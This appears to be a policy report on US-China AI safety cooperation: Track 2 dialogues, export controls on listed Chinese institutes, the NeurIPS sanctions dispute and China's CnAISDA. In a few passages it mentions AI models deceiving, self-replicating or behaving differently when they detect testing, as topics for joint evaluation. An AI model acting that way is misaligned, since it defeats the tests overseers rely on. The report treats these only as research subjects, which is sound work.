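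The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this. A government can make such an excuse credible only if it has already shown its rival how carefully it tests its weapons. So the group began to draft standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Because neither military would let the other investigate on its territory, the standards would have to give the other side some confidence that the weapon's owner had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed.

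The former official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The article includes no Chinese participant's view, so this description may flatter the American side. But the exercise exposed a real problem, which the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 will also face.

Shanahan's group had spent its first years on definitions. He recalls that the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. The Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system", for example. Some exchanges went badly even when everyone understood the words. A Chinese official once suggested a safety level of 75% and, when the Americans objected, asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The former official thought the Chinese official may have been joking.

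### How an idea reaches a government

Shanahan credits years of quiet Track 2 work for the leaders' promise in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. Published accounts from that spring suggest how this could have worked:

1. The experts agreed among themselves. In April 2024, seven months before the promise, Brookings reported that both its team and Tsinghua's believed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
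2. American participants told officials. The US team in Thailand met Pentagon staff beforehand and planned to see them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped that the Chinese side did the same.
3. Officials recommended the subject to their leaders. The participant doubted that AI would have been among the results of the 2023 Woodside summit without Track 2, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated topic.
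4. Biden and Xi made the promise in Lima.

The best evidence here is the date of the Brookings article. It was published before anyone had made the promise, so it could not have been written to claim credit for it. But the date shows only that the experts' proposal came first. Officials could have thought of such an obvious promise on their own, and a memo recording where the wording came from would be much stronger evidence.

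All of these accounts come from people who took part in the dialogues. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, whose institute also has an interest in showing results, does not credit Track 2 with the presidents' agreement. In his chapter of the report with Xiao and colleagues, he goes straight from the Geneva talks to the agreement, though he may have thought it unwise to claim a share of Xi's achievement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that Track 2 statements have "informed" later official negotiations. Its examples are the IDAIS texts from Ditchley and Beijing, so it does not confirm Shanahan's account of the nuclear promise.

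Sarah Beran, the former National Security Council official, by contrast, told KPBS that the US government already wanted to resume military talks and used unofficial meetings to find out at what level and on which topics China might accept them. If Beijing had disliked the proposals, Washington could have said they were only the views of private citizens.

Beran was better placed than Shanahan to know what happened, since she worked inside the government that used the ideas. The break in the talks and their later resumption are also on the public record. But she is about to lead the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several Track 2 dialogues, so she has a reason to speak well of such dialogues. Restoring a channel both militaries had used before is also easier than agreeing on limits for a new technology.

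The National Committee, which has run exchanges with China since the ping-pong diplomacy of the early 1970s, also takes ideas from governments. Beran said in September 2026 that the committee would open the discussion at its next meeting with whatever Trump and Xi jointly said about AI. Even one vague sentence from a summit can help, because Chinese participants then know that the subject is safe to discuss.

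Scientists sometimes reach Chinese officials directly. After the Shanghai meeting in 2025, the IDAIS participants presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner who signed the statement, also met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, who is one of China's 24 most senior officials. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, his main subject in public that week, but the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed.

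There are clearer signs of influence at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host that meeting. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, and a follow-up report tested 18 models against it. The framework uses red lines and early-warning indicators, much like the statements from Beijing and Venice. The dangers it lists include hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, which cover most of the Beijing red lines. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. The framework's structure could also have come from Western companies' safety frameworks, which Concordia AI says it resembles. Either way, Chinese researchers have turned ideas that Chinese and foreign scientists jointly endorsed into tests of AI models.

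### What participants say about who is ahead

Shanahan told KPBS that China sees itself as an underdog in AI. In 2026, for the first time, he heard Chinese participants openly admit that they trail in some areas and want to talk anyway. He was paraphrasing what he had heard in closed meetings, and other Americans may have heard something different.

The timing of the remark makes it doubtful support for Bessent's claim that China talks because it is behind. Shanahan had been meeting Chinese experts since about 2020, and Brookings since 2019, so the Chinese side was talking long before he heard it admit to a gap. The admission also came as the gap on public benchmarks was closing, which may have made it easier. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones in October,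 compared with 15% earlier in the year. Public benchmarks tend to overstate how well Chinese models perform, but they are what most people see.

The remark is more significant given Beijing's refusal to join nuclear arms-control talks while its arsenal was far smaller. If Shanahan heard correctly, at least some Chinese experts don't think being behind should prevent talks on AI. They might still cite the gap to oppose an agreement that limited what China could build.

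Other participants talk less about rank. Sacks, the specialist on Chinese technology, hears "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. He was struck to hear from Beijing that AI was moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, his counterpart on stage at a UN conference in Geneva that summer, writes that the real question "is not simply who leads".

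According to KPBS, American officials tend to worry about hacking and loss of control, while Chinese officials tend to worry about the stability of their regime and about making their own hardware. The American lead bears directly on the hardware problem. Chinese experts may therefore be relaxed about that lead when discussing a runaway model, but much less so when discussing computing power.

### Who is missing, and what happens afterwards

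The dialogues draw on a small group of people. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the brain scientist Zeng Yi and the investor and AI researcher Zhang HongJiang were the only signatories from Chinese institutions in 2023, and all four also signed in Beijing and Venice. Having the same people return builds trust, and the Brookings organisers count their consistent teams as a strength. But Chinese scientists who have already signed three statements about catastrophic risk don't need persuading to sign another, so their agreement is weak evidence about the views of Chinese researchers who have never attended.

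Few of the people who build the strongest models take part. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's research chief signed the statement in Beijing, and researchers from Zhipu AI and Anthropic signed the one in Venice. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba among the signatories of the first three statements. Unlike professors, who mostly have to guess, company researchers know which tests their employers run before a release and which they skip under pressure.

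The shortage matters more in the policy dialogues, whose members are mainly former officials and security scholars. They can agree that humans should control AI weapons, but they need engineers to work out how to test for it. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for technical exchanges on problems such as testing a model that detects it is being tested, and those exchanges need people who have tried such testing.

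The scientists' requests have also tended to weaken. In 2023 they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and they repeated the figure in Beijing. In Venice they asked instead for funds worth "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. The London statement has no figure and drops the call to register powerful models. The signatories may have decided to ask for things governments might do. They can't make their own employers comply, and the statements set no date for checking what anyone has done.

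American participants also struggle to get officials to listen. Some told KPBS that the Trump administration pays less attention to the dialogues than earlier administrations did. Li blames a split in Washington. He says the safety researchers who meet Chinese counterparts and the security specialists who brief Congress work largely separately and have different funders. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, so they can reach officials more easily, but this closeness also makes foreigners wonder whose opinions they are hearing.

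Participants also accept that the other side may be spying on them. The former official in the Thailand group assumes that somebody at every meeting has the job of collecting information on the Americans. He doesn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. This helps when the Americans want Beijing to receive a message, but it offers no protection if a participant reveals something useful for building models or weapons.

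Edelman defends Track 2 on practical grounds. Serving officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they can use experts who do, and both governments can deny any connection with the results. This deniability lets governments explore ideas easily, but also makes it easy for them to ignore those ideas. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in a dialogue on economics that includes AI, told KPBS that such talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground for official ones, but can't make up for leaders' failure to lead.

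The Geneva talks of May 2024 support Kennedy's point. By then, Brookings had been discussing military AI with Chinese experts for more than four years, and in the weeks before the meeting it published a list of subjects on which the two governments could make progress. Ryan Hass, who helps run the Brookings dialogue, now calls the official session "shambolic". He says the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and what they would achieve, because their governments had not done the diplomatic preparation.

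## How Western governments separate Chinese researchers from the Chinese state

In March 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) hosted the meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI. A year later, the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, so American exports to it now need a licence. The government had added Zhipu AI, whose head had signed the red lines, two months earlier. An American researcher may still discuss the red lines with either organisation, but sending either one unpublished software without a licence could be a crime.

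Governments can't easily find out whom a Chinese scientist answers to, so they rely on facts they can check. They may look at where a researcher works or studied, the person's citizenship, the subject of the research, or the activity, such as publishing a paper or shipping a chip. Many rules combine these. Canada's 2024 policy on sensitive research, for example, denies federal grants to projects that advance a listed technology, such as AI, if a team member has ties to one of about a hundred named institutions, most of them Chinese.

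### What American rules look at

The most permissive American rule, National Security Decision Directive 189, bases restrictions on the kind of research being done. President Reagan issued it in 1985, when officials worried about what Soviet scientists could learn from American universities. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The government should restrict such research only by classifying it, unless a law provides otherwise.

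The export regulations apply the same idea. They don't cover published information, including the weights of open models, or software and technology that researchers produce in fundamental research and intend to publish. But the research exemption covers only results, so a chip or a company's private code isn't exempt just because a scientist needs it for an experiment. Researchers also lose the exemption if they agree to keep their results secret.

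Outside the exemption, if an American laboratory shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A Chinese engineer in California may therefore need a licence to work on an advanced chip design when an American colleague does not. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. It treats Communist Party officials and dissidents alike because it is based on citizenship.

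The US-China science agreement limits cooperation by subject. The two governments first signed it in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024, and renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. University scientists don't need the agreement to work together. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would need another basis, such as Bessent's dialogue with Beijing, for joint tests with a Chinese institute.

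Congress has also restricted whole agencies. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in its annual spending laws, has barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can take part in such a project only if Congress authorises it or the agency certifies that it carries no risk of leaking technology. Multilateral meetings are exempt.

The amendment has also covered the White House science office. In May 2011 the office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors ruled that it had broken the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress can't choose the president's diplomats for him. The office, now under Michael Kratsios, works on AI policy, so the dispute could return if the office ran technical talks with China.

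NASA has sometimes gone further than the amendment requires. In 2013, organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese citizens, which the agency's head later called a mistake. In September 2025, NASA cut off Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings and networks, wherever they worked, although the amendment concerns cooperation with Chinese organisations.

Visa officers look at a person's past affiliations. A 2020 proclamation by President Trump, which President Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have had ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would also revoke the visas of Chinese students who had connections to the Communist Party or studied in "critical fields". The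 party has about 100 million members, and Rubio did not define the fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000.

In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer scientist at a leading American public university says he now finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He blames a chilling effect, though China's AI companies and laboratories have also become more attractive.

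### Zhipu and BAAI on the Entity List

A committee from the US Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can list an organisation if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation acts against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, even without proof that it has harmed the United States.

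The committee added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that they help modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) is a little more specific about BAAI, added on 25 March, accusing it of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence, and of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military. Neither notice names a contract or a project, so outsiders can't judge how close the military links were or whether they involved the people who work on safety.

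For both organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the export regulations, even harmless items, and officials refuse licences by default. BAAI's listing also covers some goods made abroad with American technology. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reports that BAAI criticised the decision and asked to be removed from the list, calling AI a resource for all humanity, like electricity. Its chances are poor because removal requires a unanimous committee vote, rather than the majority needed to add an organisation, so a single department can block it.

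The notice that added Zhipu to the list also removed three Indian organisations, two of them nuclear research centres, to make joint research easier. Indian reactors and reprocessing plants that are outside international inspection stayed on the list. So the committee could separate an institution from its most sensitive facilities when the US government wanted to cooperate with it. In principle, it could do the same for a Chinese institute with a safety group and a military project. But India is a US partner, and a reactor is easier to track than software that one group could pass to another.

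The committee can also list one part of a large organisation. In September 2025, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) added the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not the whole academy, because of the center's work on military space activities and quantum technology.

Ownership may soon count as well. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign organisation at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so two listed parties holding 30% and 20% would trigger the rule. The restrictions pass from an owner to the company it owns, so the rule would cover a start-up owned by Zhipu but would not cover Tsinghua for holding shares in Zhipu. On 9 November 2026, the department extended its suspension of the rule to 10 January 2027, the day the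 trade truce with China expires. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule is unchanged and will return after that date unless the department acts again.

### A joint evaluation with a listed institute

Suppose a safety researcher at an American university and a scientist at BAAI want to study together whether AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Whether the export regulations allow this depends on what the American shares with BAAI.

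| Step in the project | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Meet, and discuss published research | Allowed |
| Each download an open-weight model and run published tests on it | Allowed |
| Receive test software from BAAI | Allowed, because the list restricts exports to BAAI rather than imports from it |
| Send BAAI new test code that the two will publish | Probably allowed as fundamental research |
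| Send BAAI test software that will stay secret | Licence needed, with refusal likely |
| Send chips or the weights of a closed model | Licence needed, with refusal likely |
| Let BAAI question a closed American model online | Unclear |
| Invite the BAAI scientist to work in the American laboratory | Depends on the visa and on what the laboratory shares |

CAISI keeps some of its tests private so that developers can't train for them, but an evaluator who keeps a test secret loses the exemption for fundamental research. The tests most worth sharing for a reliable comparison are therefore among the hardest to share legally. The two scientists could avoid part of this problem by each keeping their own secret tests, running them on the same open-weight model and publishing only the scores.

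It is also unclear whether a list of test questions counts as technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A set of questions for a chatbot may not fit that definition, though questions about making a weapon might fit it much better. The researcher would be wise to ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion, since a wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison.

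Online access is also uncertain, because a model's answers could contain controlled information. The department has long held, however, that offering computing power over the internet is not an export of software, because the customer receives no copy. Its November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold far above the computing power a small evaluation would use. American developers may also refuse access, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

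The November rule also rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, National Law Review reports. The Diffusion Rule would have created worldwide controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the rule. American companies still cannot freely send closed weights to BAAI, because its listing covers anything subject to the regulations.

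The Entity List names the institute rather than its staff, but if the BAAI scientist came to the United States, giving them something to take back to work might well count as giving it to the institute. It would be safe to discuss published results with the scientist, but not to share unpublished company code.

The rules also depend on who funds the work. The Wolf Amendment restricts the use of NASA grants for joint projects with Chinese institutions, and other federal agencies require grant applicants to disclose their foreign affiliations and support.

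The Commerce Department already makes an exception for work on technical standards, which could help. After it listed Huawei in 2019, American companies held back from standards meetings because they feared that speaking in front of Huawei's engineers might be an illegal export. This risked leaving the standards to Huawei. In 2020 the department allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei for standards that would be published, and in 2022 it extended this to other listed organisations. A test for AI models might qualify if it went through a standards body, but might not if it were developed in a private project.

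Universities may be stricter than the law. Retraction Watch's *U.S. university asks journal to remove professor's name from paper* (2026) reports that a physics journal removed an American professor's name from an article at his university's request. The university objected because a coauthor worked at a Chinese university flagged over national security concerns. A published physics paper is a clear example of fundamental research. A researcher who asked that university to approve a joint AI evaluation would probably be refused, even if every step were legal.

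### The China Initiative

Much of this caution dates from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding their Chinese jobs or grants from American funding agencies, often without accusing them of passing on secrets.

A database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021 contained 77 cases from the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, partly because some cases were still pending and some defendants were abroad. The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors, though. They accused Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee of hiding a post at a Chinese university from NASA, which the Wolf Amendment restricts from funding work with China. A judge acquitted him in September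 2021, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud the agency. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the initiative the next month, saying that it had created a perception of bias but denying that prosecutors had been biased.

Xie and colleagues (2023), in the journal *PNAS*, measured the effect on scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Their survey, taken between December 2021 and March 2022, drew 1,304 responses from academics with tenured or tenure-track posts:

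- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers;
- 65% worried about collaborating with China;
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45% of those who had won federal grants now intended to avoid applying for them.

These figures may overstate the fear, because frightened people had more reason to answer. There was also no earlier survey to compare them with, and the pandemic had increased hostility towards Asian Americans. But Xie and colleagues also tracked the addresses scientists listed on their papers, and found that a growing number of Chinese scientists were moving from the United States to China. That evidence doesn't depend on who answered a survey, although better jobs in China could explain part of the movement.

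Another study in the same journal, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. It compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating links to China in 2018, the first group's research output declined relative to the second's. The pandemic is a less likely explanation here because it affected both groups.

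AI research collaboration between the United States and China shows a similar break. It peaked in 2019, according to an analysis of 1.4 million publications by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, reported by The Wire China. The China Initiative was not the only possible cause, since the Entity List was growing in those years and borders closed in 2020. Four years after the initiative ended, Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

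The scientists most affected are also well placed to act as go-betweens, because a Chinese-born professor in the United States often speaks both Chinese and English and has former classmates in Chinese laboratories. If two-thirds of these scientists worry about working with China, dialogues will depend more on a few foreigners and interpreters.

### NeurIPS and the wrong link

In March 2026, a mistake over American sanctions set off a boycott of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in AI research. In its handbook, published on 23 March, the conference said it could not accept papers from "Specially Designated Nationals" or anyone affiliated with them. Specially Designated Nationals are people and organisations that the US Treasury has blocked. American sanctions law forbids providing them with services, and the organisers count reviewing and publishing papers as services.

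The rule was narrow, but the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that also covers milder sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the tool went beyond the restrictions NeurIPS had to follow. Huawei, for example, appears in it because Americans may not invest in the company, a ban unrelated to conference papers. Readers who followed the link concluded that Huawei could no longer submit, and Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported this as the policy's effect.

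Chinese organisations reacted within days, as Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) describes. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit or review papers, and threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation followed the next day. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would not count that year's NeurIPS papers as achievements in its evaluations.

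NeurIPS apologised the same day and corrected the link. In *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), the organisers blame a miscommunication between the foundation that runs the conference and its lawyers, and say they never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law requires. They still seem confused about the law, because their *Institutional Eligibility* page lists the Treasury's sanctions office as part of the State Department.

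The apology settled the legal question but did not end the dispute. CAST afterwards reaffirmed and clarified its measures, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* (2026). It would still not pay for travel to the conference, but scholars were free to submit papers and to attend with other funding. Authors could ask the relevant academic society to assess their 2026 papers, as CAST's first statement had allowed. CAST also promised not to attach any political or moral meaning to submitting. In April, however, a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers would stay away for fear that taking part would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Similar fears lead American researchers to avoid Chinese universities.

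聯合新聞網 wrongly reported that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Entity List. The Commerce Department maintains that list, and an institute that appeared only there could have submitted under either version of the policy. If journalists and conference lawyers mix up the lists, a graduate student deciding whether to email a colleague in Beijing can hardly be expected to tell them apart.

The dispute mattered because Chinese researchers contribute so much to NeurIPS. In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of papers there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. Chinese science bodies have since asked the organisers of domestic conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. If this works, Western safety researchers will lose one of the easiest places to meet Chinese colleagues without a formal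 dialogue.

The US government can fix such problems when it wants to. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal let an American engineering society keep reviewing and editing papers from Iran, Cuba and other such countries.

### How allies draw the line

Britain leaves more of the decision to universities. In its "Trusted Research" guidance, the government asks them to check a partner's military links and consider how a foreign government might use the results, and a government team advises them on difficult cases. The state decides directly whether foreigners can come to Britain to study or research certain sensitive subjects, and most who aren't citizens of a short list of friendly countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office. China is not on the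 list, so Chinese applicants are checked individually, whereas the American visa proclamation bars people because of a past link to an institution.

In May 2024, the European Union's members agreed on a research security recommendation that names no country and asks institutions to weigh the risks of each project. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, however, excludes Chinese organisations from "innovation actions", the projects closest to producing something for the market. It has left more room for them in earlier-stage research. This resembles the American distinction between fundamental research and product development.

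Western governments have used a broader test for cooperation between their AI safety institutes. The institutes' international network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, although it had taken part in the Bletchley summit a year earlier. One practical excuse was that China had no obvious institute to send, since its counterpart organisation, CnAISDA, did not appear until 2025. Chinese researchers have no part in designing the joint tests that members run on AI models.

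Although China is excluded from the network, members can still work with Chinese scientists elsewhere. In April 2025, Singapore, a member, brought together researchers from China, the United States and other countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It could do this because no rule required it to treat every Chinese scientist as a representative of Beijing.

### Whom broad tests keep out

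Officials have good reasons to judge institutions rather than individuals. A university can't investigate a foreign scientist's loyalties, and Chinese law can require even honest scientists to hand over what they know. A published list of institutions is at least predictable. Officials also have reason to be cautious, because no one can recover American software once an institute passes it to the Chinese army, while a missed conversation can happen later. China's theft of American warhead design information shows that the danger is real.

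Separating researchers from the state is difficult because the institutions with the best AI scientists tend to attract both military customers and foreign safety researchers. Zhipu signed the AI companies' safety pledges in Seoul eight months before the United States added it to the entity list. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) described the listing as a downside of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government and predicted that it would harm international cooperation. That closeness also makes Zhipu's researchers useful to talk to, if what they hear reaches officials.

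The list doesn't consistently reflect how dangerous an organization is either. The White House kept DeepSeek off it for the sake of a summit, so an American researcher can send DeepSeek things that would need a licence to send to BAAI. Exceptions like this make it harder to defend the list on security grounds when it blocks safety research.

The effect of the two listings is hard to judge. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was only months behind the frontier in hacking by mid-2026, but it might have been closer without the listing. Britain's AI Security Institute could test its model because Z.ai had published the weights. Evaluators can therefore find out what a listed company's finished open-weight models can do without contacting the company, but they need contact to learn which tests it ran before the release, what failed, and what it fixed.

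A rule based on activity would protect such conversations better than one based on the institution. The Commerce Department could keep the ban on chips, closed weights and military work but let Americans share safety tests with listed institutes, as it already allows some sharing for technical standards. This would weaken the broad rule only slightly, provided the shared tests did not reveal how to build a more capable model or a weapon. Officials would have to specify in advance which tests can be shared, because researchers won't make that judgment themselves if they could go to prison.

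## How independent Chinese AI researchers are of their government

Most Chinese AI researchers whom foreigners meet are not officials, but few are fully independent of the government. How close they are to it depends largely on where they work.

### Universities, laboratories, companies and advisers

Every public university in China has a Communist Party committee that ranks above its president, and the president is generally a party official too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that this keeps universities' research priorities in line with the government's. This is better evidence about which fields get funded than about what a professor will tell a foreign colleague.

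Researchers at state laboratories are closer to the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests models, works on standards and advises on policy. Between them, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory test models for answers that the government thinks harm China's image and for dangers that worry foreign scientists, such as help with making chemical weapons.

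Company researchers work for private employers, which the industry ministry reaches through an alliance of AI firms. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Five more had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI, though the companies' accounts of how they comply are fairly generic. By then, only three Chinese companies had signed the international pledges from the Seoul summit.

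Policy scholars can have a more direct route into government. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Legal scholars write entire draft laws, hoping officials will borrow from them. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) gives a precedent from privacy law. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led an expert draft in 2019 and took part in the legislative process, and the law China adopted in 2021 resembles his draft in places.

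Three academic groups have drafted AI laws. Under one draft, a company that punished an employee for reporting safety concerns would face a penalty of at least twelve months' wages. That would protect company researchers somewhat from their employers, but not from the state.

### The duty to help the intelligence services

The National Intelligence Law of June 2017 applies to all of these researchers. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. According to a summary by China Justice Observer, intelligence agencies may also require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary" help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called such obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". The authorities can detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but the law does not distinguish obstruction from failing to help, so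 a scientist can't be sure that a polite refusal is safe.

Sources disagree about how far the law reaches. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) claims that it compels Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. That overstates the law, which requires people to help the intelligence services but doesn't order everyone to spy. A bulletin from the American counterintelligence centre, NCSC, warns only that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist.

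Intelligence agencies don't publish their requests, so outsiders can't tell how often they ask AI researchers for anything. The duty to comply applies equally to a ministry's adviser and a professor who has never met an official, so foreigners can't use it to choose between them. It is sensible to assume that the Chinese government can obtain anything a foreigner tells a Chinese colleague.

China's policy of military-civil fusion raises a similar worry. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the industry ministry that takes part in international policy discussions, says it provides testing services to the military industry and helps turn "military-civilian innovation" into products. This does not show that its AI policy staff work for the army. The American government has also accused BAAI and Zhipu of helping the military, without naming a project.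 Some military links are real, but it is unclear how many AI safety researchers they involve.

### Permission to travel

In 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported. They did not ban travel there. The officials feared that travellers might reveal how far China had got in AI, or that the Americans might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

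By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. It is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

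Since 15 September 2026, a State Council regulation has allowed the commerce ministry and other departments to bar citizens from leaving China for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (State Council, 2026, Article 4). The same article caps exit bans for other offences at three years but sets no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials need not tell people why they can't leave if the explanation might affect national security.

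The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) report that Chinese officials say the regulation is mainly about traveller safety, the entry of foreigners and the agents who handle travel documents. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders will learn how Beijing uses its "wide remit" only once there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Until then, a researcher who wants to discuss test methods abroad has to guess whether those methods count as controlled technology.

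The travel limits make it harder to bring company researchers into the unofficial dialogues, where they were already scarce. Organisers can meet them in China instead, though they may speak less candidly there. The limits also suggest that Beijing does not fully trust these researchers, since it would have less reason to keep them at home if it were sure what they would say abroad.

### CnAISDA, a network with official support

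CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is hard to classify as state or non-state. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, trace it to a small group of scientists and scholars with contacts abroad.

Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In May 2023, several signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At Bletchley that November, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, and some of the Chinese scientists began to want one for China.

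The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up in public at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States. A month later, the party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's official one. CnAISDA's founders launched it in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

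Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan are at Tsinghua. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee for AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs Tsinghua's security centre. Her name is not on the association's website, but she announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she wrote that it had government support.

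The members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID. The government combined existing institutions, so it didn't have to choose one over the others. CCID is the surprising member because it has little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development in a group with many safety specialists.

It is uncertain which ministry backed the creation of CnAISDA. The internet regulator and the science and industry ministries have all shaped China's AI rules, but Singer and colleagues think the backer may have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by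 an official. Huo's statement is consistent with NDRC backing but does not prove it.

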